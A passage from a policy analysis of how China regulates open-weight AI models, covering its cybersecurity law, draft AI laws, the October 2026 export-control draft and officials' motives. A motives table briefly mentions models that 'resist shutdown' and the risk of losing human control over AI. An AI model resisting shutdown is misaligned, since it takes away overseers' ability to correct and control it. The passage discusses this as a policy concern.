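By this reasoning, a lab that only publishes general-purpose weights has a better defence than a company that sells a specialised derivative. But the case was about copyright, and Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a derivative used in a cyberattack.

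### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China's Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI on 1 January 2026. Article 20, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk assessment and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI regulations a basis in statute.

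The law's ban on hacking tools comes closer to covering open weights. Article 29 forbids providing programs or tools specifically used for activities such as breaking into networks or stealing data. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can write exploits, but people also use it for ordinary programming, so a prosecutor would struggle to call it such a tool. A derivative fine-tuned and advertised for break-ins would fit the ban much better. Article 29 also forbids knowingly giving technical support to people who are endangering networks, but a lab that publishes weights usually doesn't know who has downloaded them.

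Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes two other changes. The maximum fine for most network operators that neglect their security duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) in cases with grave consequences. That is still small for a company like DeepSeek, which was raising billions of dollars. The law also now covers any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas before it covered only harm to critical infrastructure. Chinese authorities can freeze assets or impose other sanctions if the consequences are grave. They could therefore pursue a foreigner who used a downloaded Qwen model to attack a Chinese company.

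### Drafts of a general AI law

China has no general AI law. The national legislature listed one in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Legal 500 found no published official draft. The drafts in circulation come from scholars and have no legal force.

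*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, March 2024) proposed treating foundation models above a certain size and scale of use as "critical AI". Their developers would have to assess the risks at least once a year and prepare an emergency plan. But Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Read literally, this would let a lab train a model large enough to count as critical, publish it under the MIT licence and avoid those duties.

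Article 90 would make a foundation model's provider jointly liable if the provider knew that someone was using a derivative illegally and did nothing, but the article exempts open-source foundation models. That exemption would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded all such models. The drafters may have meant "free and open-source" more narrowly than "open-source", but the draft defines neither term. Under the narrower meaning, Kimi K3, whose licence restricts some large commercial hosts, might not qualify.

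Another group, led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has written a Model AI Law. The group added provisions on open-source AI in April 2024, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). The June 2025 version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, proposes incentives for open source and a "negative list" licensing system, which would require permits only for listed activities.

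Some of the proposals made in 2026 would restrict publication itself. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May. There Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file it with regulators.
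- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or help them find flaws in computer systems. Applied literally, the second criterion would cover GLM-5.3 and probably most strong coding models.

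Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing is converging on tiered rules. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because it comes largely from academics and a commentary account run by state television, and they acknowledge that the idea had not reached legislation. The idea also faces opposition from industry. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance research at Alibaba's research institute, accepts classification by risk but argues for lighter rules on open-source AI, because outside developers can inspect it and find its flaws faster. Alibaba has an obvious commercial interest in lighter rules.

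### Official guidance on open-source risks

The government's clearest warning about open weights before October 2026 came in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. China Daily (2025) reports that the preface gives the open release of efficient, lightweight models as one reason for the update. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework warns that defects in a published model can spread to its derivatives, and that published models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

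For these risks, the framework recommends only better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Some of its other recommendations are more concrete. It says developers should leave sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data, which is the kind of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested. It also suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, though such a switch would be reliable only for hosted models.

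Chinese guidance can turn into rules quickly. The first framework appeared in September 2024, and four months later the same standards committee drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of its use. A grade based partly on intelligence could serve as a threshold for publishing weights, though Sheehan and Singer describe the present system as high-level and somewhat bureaucratic.

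China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for "trigger-based regulation". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* explains this as letting innovation proceed and intervening quickly when a concrete risk appears. This could work well for a hosted chatbot. But when a model's weights are published, people may have already downloaded it before the first clear sign of danger, and regulators could then restrict only its successors.

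### What officials can do without a new law

Webster thinks Beijing could stop releases by "legal or other means", and the other means may be faster. Officials would have few companies to persuade. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues count twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model with at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026. All twelve had released at least one model of that size. Most of the labs want to serve the Chinese public, so the CAC could discourage a company from publishing weights by delaying the filing for its chatbot. Permits and state-linked investors give the government further influence.

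Regulators can also call companies in for talks. Cheung and Wang report that the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July 2026. Officials at those meetings raised the possibility of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, which would put pressure on individual employees. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, reportedly out of concern that they might reveal secrets or be detained. This shows that officials can influence founders, but it gives little evidence of how officials view open weights.

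Domestic websites are easier to control than foreign ones. ModelScope, Alibaba's alternative to Hugging Face, holds about 170,000 models, compared with more than 2 million on Hugging Face. The CAC's periodic Qinglang campaigns to clean up the internet now extend to open-source communities, chinapolicy reports. Officials can penalise a host that fails to verify its users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly. Alibaba Cloud is also helping to draft a technical standard for model-sharing sites.

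Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking them. China already blocks Hugging Face, but the block does not stop foreigners from getting Chinese weights.

### The software vulnerability rules as a precedent

China already restricts one kind of technical publication on security grounds. In July 2021 the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on flaws in software and other network products, which took effect that September (Duan and Xie 2021). A supplier that discovers a flaw must report it to the industry ministry within two days, according to the law firm Garrigues. If the flaw is in another company's component, the supplier must also notify that company immediately. The report must identify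 the product and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the ministry's database passes the information on to national cybersecurity centres.

Under the rules, researchers can tell a product's maker about a flaw, even if the maker is abroad, but not other foreign organisations or individuals, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). They generally have to wait for a fix before publishing. Vumetric says anyone who finds a flaw must inform the government, whereas Garrigues and SESEC say the two-day deadline applies to suppliers.

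The best-known penalty involved Log4j, a free logging tool built into software around the world. On 24 November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a severe flaw in it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation that maintains the tool. The industry ministry said it received a report of the flaw on 9 December, 15 days later. On 22 December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity information-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba was allowed to tell Apache, but the ministry faulted it for not informing the government promptly.

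The case shows that Beijing will discipline a major company for following ordinary open-source practice without keeping the state informed, and it did so less than four months after the rules took effect. Officials could write a similar rule for AI, requiring labs to send them test results and wait for permission before publishing weights.

But a ban on publishing a software flaw can end once the flaw is fixed, whereas officials might have to keep the weights of a model that could help with biological weapons private indefinitely. This would hurt a lab far more than delaying a vulnerability report. The Log4j penalty, the loss of a partnership for six months, was also mild and would probably not deter a lab from a release its business depended on.

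The 2021 rules may already affect AI labs whose models find software flaws. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 has found flaws in open-source projects. Z.ai could tell the projects' maintainers about an unpublished flaw, but the rules would bar it from giving the details to a foreign evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anyone abroad who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can look for the same flaws without going through Z.ai or the Chinese ministry.

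## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

The 2021 vulnerability rules restrict what people may publish about a software flaw, but not the models that find flaws. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would cover models. Under the draft, a lab would need a licence before it published the weights of a model above certain thresholds, but the government would grant it more or less as soon as the lab applied.

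### The export catalogue and the TikTok dispute

The draft would amend China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) maintains with the science ministry. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The grounds for a ban include national security, public morals and human health, according to MOFCOM's *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023).

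Each entry has a number, a name and a set of "control points", which narrow it to particular versions of the technology. Readers can decode the number using CSET's (2025) translation of the July 2025 catalogue. The first two digits give the year of the announcement, the next two give the industry, and the last letter is J for prohibited or X for restricted. The draft's entry for the largest AI models is 266504X, a restricted technology announced in 2026.

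In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later, while ByteDance was negotiating with buyers, the two ministries added new technologies to the restricted list. One was personalised content recommendation based on data analysis, which TikTok uses to choose videos for its users. The entry did not name TikTok and took effect at once. ByteDance promised to comply, so no buyer could get the algorithm without Beijing's approval, and the sale stalled.

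Officials had used a general entry to gain a veto over one deal. But that deal had few possible buyers and a contract officials could examine. A lab that publishes weights has no contract with most of the people who download them.

Not all later revisions have added restrictions. In December 2022 the ministries proposed deleting 32 entries and adding seven, which would leave 139, according to 商务部's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022).

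### The thresholds in Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry published the new draft as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). It followed consultations with AI and chip companies, which TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported in July. The draft covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The 23 in AI concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to a MOFCOM spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

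The draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

These figures come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an entry-by-entry explainer of the announcement's annex. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave the same three. For parameters, Stan has "more than" 2 trillion and Token Runner has "at least" 2 trillion. The difference would matter only for a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters, but DeepSeek is training one of about that size, according to 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026).

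Chinese labs can reach the parameter threshold more easily than the training-compute threshold. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 exceed the parameter threshold, but DeepSeek V4-Pro does not. The next generation of models will probably exceed it, because Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans a model with 8 trillion parameters and Alibaba plans one with 5 to 10 trillion.

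Only the third condition measures ability, and only relative to other models. It would restrict a harmless model that ranked ninth and stop restricting a dangerous level of ability once ten better models existed. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, according to the full answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). This approach makes sense for protecting a technological lead but would be a poor way to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands.

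Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. The table combines the spokesperson's answers with the accounts by Stan and Token Runner.

| Technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Large models of any size trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
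| Other advanced agents, with thresholds that include 60 agents working at once and 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |

China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the ban as covering models trained on key sensitive national data. Even a small model could therefore fall under the ban if a ministry or a state power company had trained it on its own records. A general model trained mostly on public text is less likely to be covered.

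### Why publishing could be easier than selling a private copy

The spokesperson named open-sourcing first among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences or similar help, which would let companies export with little more than a filing. Chinese companies that build data centres abroad or do joint research with foreign resources would get the same treatment. Under the announcement, the controls exclude technology already in the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper.

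Selling online access to a restricted model does not count as exporting it. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that officials distinguish between using a service and transferring the technology behind it. The spokesperson's exceptions also include lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, which fit this distinction badly because some weights leave the country.

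| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Not an export of the model |
| The company's own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| A foreign customer's servers | Export, apparently with an ordinary licence |
| New open-weight release | Export, with an automatic licence |
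| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

A lab would apparently need an ordinary licence to let a foreign bank run a restricted model on the bank's own servers before the weights are published. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have up to 30 working days to review such an application, and another 15 to issue the licence once the parties have signed a contract. If the lab instead published the weights worldwide, it would get an automatic licence and the bank could download the model, so a lab in a hurry might find publishing easier than selling to a single customer.

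The spokesperson also promised extra help for technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. This gives members no advantage with open weights, which non-members can also download.

The draft would require a lab to obtain a licence before it publishes a model, a legal step that the 2023 Measures lack and that a government could use if it later wanted restraint. As drafted, officials would grant the licence automatically, and the catalogue would then no longer cover the model. A later announcement could replace the automatic licence with case-by-case review for models not yet published, without changing anything else.

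The spokesperson applied the API exemption to restricted models, but a model trained on core data is prohibited. Its entry also describes a model that provides a service, so a lab probably could not offer one abroad even through an API.

### Three hypothetical releases

Take three invented models, none of them trained on core or important data and none built for hacking.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
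|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (active per token) | 300 billion (20 billion) | 2.4 trillion (80 billion) | 1.2 trillion (40 billion) |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 40 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Global rank on the day of release | About 25th | About 15th | None yet, probably top ten |
| Status | Free to export | Restricted | Unclear |

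Model A's developer can publish the weights without a licence, but it should still check any agent software it bundles with the model, because advanced agents have a separate entry.

Model B is restricted only because of its parameter count. Its developer can sell API access without a licence from the first day, but must file before uploading the weights. The automatic licence should follow.

The draft is less clear about a Chinese company that fine-tuned the published Model B. The derivative would also have 2.4 trillion parameters, so on a literal reading it would be a restricted model, although nearly everything in it is already public. The exclusion for public technology might cover the original weights but not the company's improvements. If the company planned to publish the derivative, it could file and get the automatic licence. If it planned to install the derivative on a foreign customer's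 servers, whether it needed an ordinary licence could depend on whether the exclusion covered those improvements.

The third condition depends on a model's rank at the time of export, but a model has no rank on public evaluations until someone outside the lab has tested it. If the developer publishes Model C's weights on launch day, the controls arguably don't restrict the export. Model C may rank sixth a week later, but by then the weights are public and the controls no longer apply.

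The usual delay between a Chinese model's hosted launch and the release of its weights gives evaluators time to rank it. If Model C entered the top ten during that delay, its developer would need a licence that it did not need on launch day. Officials could apply the requirement from launch day by accepting the developer's own benchmark results as evidence of rank. They would also have to decide which evaluations count, and whether several versions of one closed model can fill more than one of the ten places.

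While the licence is automatic, a developer would save only some paperwork by publishing early. But if officials began refusing licences, a developer that expected a refusal would have a strong reason to publish on launch day.

### Whether the cyber entries cover a general model

The spokesperson named the draft's cyber entries but did not give their control points, so it is unclear whether they would cover a general model with strong hacking skills, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The entries could apply to any model that can do the work, or only to tools and methods made for these purposes.

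The narrower reading fits the rest of the draft better. According to the answers in 华尔街见闻, products made with a controlled technology are not covered. A company could therefore argue that a general model is a product and not a technique for writing malware. The draft also has separate entries for large models, with an automatic licence for publishing them. That licence would have little use if a total ban on malicious-code generation already covered most models that are good at programming.

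The government's reasons for the ban support the opposite reading. The spokesperson warned that non-state groups could use the technology to attack infrastructure, military and government systems. A general model with its refusals removed could help them do that, whatever its developer built it for. One answer also describes the technology as AI that generates malicious code "autonomously", a word that is not in the entry's name. If the control points require autonomy, they might cover a model that carries out an attack by itself but not one that helps a programmer write malware.

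A general model would be restricted if officials treated it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, and its developer could then presumably publish it with an automatic licence. If they treated it as a generator of malicious code, it would be prohibited, and the developer could not get a licence because China issues them only for restricted technologies. The spokesperson did not state this exception to the promise about open-sourcing, but it follows from having separate lists for restricted and prohibited technologies.

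The difference between the two entries is hard to apply to a single model. A security researcher often has to write a working exploit to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious, and an attacker can use the same exploit. GLM-5.3's record of finding flaws in open-source projects seems to fit the restricted entry, while the Firefox exploits it wrote for Epoch AI seem closer to the prohibited one.

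GLM-5.3 should fall outside both entries, since Z.ai published the weights two months before the draft. A successor would not automatically be excluded. Z.ai could argue that releasing a successor with similar hacking skills would export nothing that isn't already public. This is the marginal-risk argument, with the legal exclusion for already published weights as its baseline.

### Registration and its first users

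One part of Announcement No. 48 is already in force. Since 16 October companies have had to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It includes exports that a company had begun but not completed. 商务部 lists the cases:

- a transfer of ownership to someone abroad
- a licence to use Chinese technology abroad
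- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control
- anything else for which the ministry requires registration

A lab that publishes weights under the MIT licence gives people abroad permission to use them, so the second case seems to apply. But the form was clearly designed for ordinary sales. Companies have to name the recipient and destination country, estimate the value of the export, and describe the technology and its intended use. An open release has no particular recipient and usually no price. Safety test results are not among the main items on the ministry's list, so officials might learn from a registration that a model is coming but not how dangerous it is.

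Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, and the announcement describes no procedure for refusing a registration. Some reports of the first registrations blurred this distinction. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. In the English version that Stan quotes, the two companies thereby "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) makes the weaker claim that they completed registration, open-sourcing and overseas licensing, and does not mention anyone granting them a right.

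The next day, MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-sourcing and overseas licensing of several models, some recently released and some still to come, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, since it comes from the CCTV-linked account and neither company had immediately replied to Reuters. The account did not name the models, so the registrations don't show how MOFCOM would treat a model with strong hacking skills.

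MiniMax registered models it had already released, although the announcement's exclusion should have covered them if their weights were public. It may have done so as a precaution, or because it wanted to license unpublished versions to foreign customers.

The procedure appears to be quick, since both companies finished within six days of the announcement. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests this. The model should have needed registration because of its size before Moonshot published the weights in November. Yet the time between the hosted launch and the release of the weights was no longer than it had been for K3, before the duty existed.

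### How officials could enforce the controls

The spokesperson explained that companies have to judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers a technology. MOFCOM can check some of these judgements more easily than others. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file, and leaderboards are public. But only the lab knows how much computing it used and what data it trained on, and even the lab may not know whether a huge collection of web pages contains anything officials regard as important data.

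Before a release, officials depend largely on what the company tells them. Afterwards, they can punish the company but cannot recall the weights. The technology-trade regulations allow criminal prosecution for exporting a prohibited technology, or a restricted one without a licence. That threat should be enough to make a large lab file the required paperwork, but it would be less effective against an employee who leaked weights anonymously.

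A lab could not easily avoid the rules by uploading a model through a foreign subsidiary, because sending the weights to the subsidiary would itself be an export. Training the model abroad might work better. The spokesperson's basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and if a lab trains a model in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the weights may never have been in China. MOFCOM could answer that the training methods came from China. It could also order the company to register under the last of the four cases.

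### A curb on openness or a protection for it

Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes anxiety among the many foreign startups and research institutions that depend on Chinese models. She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. The TikTok episode supports her argument, since it showed that the ministries could add a restriction in the middle of a dispute and apply it immediately. Reuters, as quoted by Token Runner, similarly expected the rules to let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad through APIs while giving Beijing more oversight.

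Chinese commentators mostly present the draft as a protection for openness. According to 界面新闻, Yuyuan Tantian argues that MOFCOM's main purpose must be to draw boundaries, because it explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. An analyst at a large brokerage told the STAR Market Daily that the first registrations had made the route abroad clearer for general open models, and that some foreign customers had been holding back because of compliance risks. The founder of an AI startup said that smaller companies had previously been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were (财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026)).

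The text of the draft supports the state-linked account and the stock analyst on its immediate effect, although both have reasons to reassure people. The ministries could have applied the ordinary licensing procedure to open releases, delaying each one by weeks, but chose not to. Nothing in the spokesperson's answers suggests that publishing a general model's weights is dangerous in itself.

The draft is better evidence that officials want advance notice of releases and a legal means of stopping them. Thorbecke's argument doesn't depend on officials having decided to use that power. The cyber entries come closest to a limit on security grounds, and their effect on open models will depend mostly on control points that the ministries can still change.

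### The wait for a final catalogue

Public comments closed on 15 November. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's pages on 28 October, and earlier revisions suggest that a final version could take months. Comments on the 2022 draft closed on 28 January 2023, and the ministries published the final version on 21 December, almost 11 months later. The next revision took five and a half months, from the close of comments on 1 February 2025 to the final version on 15 July. The same intervals would bring the AI entries into force between late April and early October 2027, though the ministries could move faster if they considered the matter urgent.

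Until the new catalogue exists, a lab with a model of more than 2 trillion parameters has to register it but does not need a licence to publish it. Moonshot alone published two such models in 2026, and if the labs keep up that year's pace, they could well publish several more before the catalogue is in place to control their release.

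## What Chinese leaders and ministries have said and discussed

The October draft would let Beijing one day refuse a licence to a lab that wants to publish weights. Whether officials would refuse depends on what they fear, and the evidence about this varies in strength. Xi Jinping's speeches carry the most authority, but he speaks about AI in general terms. National plans and diplomatic proposals are also official but nearly as general. Anonymous accounts of ministry meetings are far more specific, but they describe ideas that the ministries had not adopted.

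### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended in person before. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026).

The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), contains four "observations". In the first, about openness, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He did not promise that Chinese labs would keep publishing their strongest models, and he did not return to open source later in the speech.

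In the second observation, Xi asked for AI that is "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He also objected to countries that define national security too broadly in AI and put their own security above that of others. He was criticising the United States without naming it, but foreign users could make the same complaint about China if it stopped them from downloading its models.

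Xi returned to the dangers of AI just before the end of his remarks. He quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, called AI's progress "staggering", and told his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

Sheehan reads Xi's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed, because open models are China's best selling point with the developing countries Xi was addressing. He thinks the old saying suggests that Xi was describing the current plan while keeping the option to change it, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Webster similarly hears a version of a formula Xi has used since 2014, which says that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition for development. That reading implies that Xi wants both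 and that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

The implications for open weights depend on what Xi means by control. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s "controllable" AI loosely meant AI technology under the Chinese state's control. Documents from the early 2020s onwards also use the word for human control over AI, and "loss of control" can refer to an industrial system that goes wrong. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers has good reason to like a Chinese model that anyone in China can run offline, but if it fears AI escaping human control, it has a reason to keep the weights private.

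The closing words probably refer, at least partly, to AI that people can no longer control. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about the same things as the international AI safety community.

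The government did not emphasize the warning afterwards. The official summary on the website of the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the line about open source and the phrase about human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. Summaries have to leave something out, so this is only weak evidence that officials did not see the sentence as a new policy.

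### Plans and diplomatic proposals

According to Sheehan, Xi's line encouraging open-source AI is very similar to an earlier one in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. The initiative also criticised unnamed countries for forming exclusive groups to hold back others. Two years later China published a longer proposal, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as an "international public good".

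In July 2026 China acted on these proposals by setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Cheung and Wang compare it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created a decade earlier. The new organisation mainly offers access to models, whereas the bank offered finance. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom they cite, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept Chinese technical standards too.

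A ban on foreign downloads would therefore take away part of what China has offered its partners. One of those partners, founding member Pakistan, has already objected to such restrictions in general. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. But Beijing could keep most of its promise by sharing models a generation behind its best, and nothing Xi said commits it to sharing the most capable ones.

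The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does little to clarify this point. Xi mentioned it in Shanghai as an opportunity for other countries and did not connect it with open source. The plan's call for "trigger-based regulation" fits his remarks about adapting to change, since both leave officials free to allow releases now and restrict them later. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford had cautioned in December 2025 that state support for open weights might not last.

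### The consultations of summer 2026

Ten days before Xi spoke, Reuters reported that officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. MOFCOM led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also took part. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. Reuters's sources were not authorised to speak and would not be named. The version in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), shows that some of the claims had more support than others.

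| What Reuters heard | Sources |
|---|---|
| Officials discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | 3 |
| The limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones | 2 |
| The scope was undecided, and the limits might apply only to future models | 2 |
| Officials discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology a national security offence | 1 |
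| Officials raised new restrictions on who can fund AI startups | 1 |

Reuters could not establish how the restrictions would work, when they might start or whether they would happen. Neither government body replied to its questions.

The Financial Times reported on 21 July (Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow, as listed by the Hoover Institution, 2026) that MOFCOM had asked AI companies about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights and the transfer of important training data abroad. The report cited two people involved in the discussions, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. The ministry also asked about stopping foreign firms such as Qualcomm and TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. The Next Web's *China weighs export controls on its own AI models and chips* adds that officials were considering clearer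 criteria for licences and stricter checks on end users.

The Financial Times described all this as undecided, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. They may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports are not necessarily independent.

The October draft partly confirmed what the sources had said. They had correctly named the export catalogue as the likely instrument, and the draft does restrict models trained on important data. But it offers an automatic licence for open releases, which is much weaker than a limit on foreign downloads. The companies may have persuaded officials to drop the stricter idea, or MOFCOM may have raised it only to hear the reaction. This difference is a good reason not to assume that officials will adopt a rule because they reportedly discussed it.

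The companies have said little in public about the consultations. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters, and The Standard reports only that regulators were weighing industry feedback. The companies have different commercial interests, so they probably would not all have objected equally. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, told an interviewer in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang). A ban on foreign downloads would leave Z.ai with only its API to offer Americans, which by Li's account they do not accept. ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, would lose much less. Alibaba falls somewhere between them because it publishes Qwen but also sells cloud services. The director of AI governance at its research institute has argued publicly for lighter rules on open models.

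The consultations did not interrupt releases. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights six days after the Financial Times report and, as Cheung and Wang note, a day ahead of its own schedule.

### Four motives and what each would restrict

Officials who want to restrict open weights could have several aims, and each would lead to a different rule. The table shows what a government would do if it had only one of these aims.

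| Motive | Models to restrict | People to keep out | What a ban on foreign downloads alone would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technology from rivals | The most advanced, whether or not they are dangerous | Foreign companies and governments | Serve the aim fairly well |
| Prevent attacks on China | Those good at hacking or at helping with weapons | Any possible attacker, including people in China | Help until someone leaks a copy |
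| Keep political control at home | Those that discuss forbidden subjects, including small ones | People in China | Nothing |
| Prevent loss of human control | Those that can act for long periods and resist shutdown | Everyone, perhaps including the developer's own staff | Very little |

A ban on foreign downloads is therefore not a safety limit. A dangerous model would still be available to everyone in China, where a criminal could misuse it or an operator could lose control of it. It would probably not stay in China either. Suppose that 10,000 people there download a model, and that each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it to someone abroad. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63%. With 1,000 downloaders it falls to about 10%, but a release limited to that few people is hardly an open one. (These numbers are invented.)

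A safety limit would also have to keep the weights from Chinese users, which would conflict with another official aim. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces want to run models offline on their own sensitive data, so they need the weights. Cheung and Wang see this as one of Beijing's main reasons for supporting open models. But officials could meet this need without giving foreigners the weights, by making releases open only inside China. According to the Reuters report, the scholars at the Supreme People's Court's roundtable in May proposed restricting some sensitive models to domestic use.

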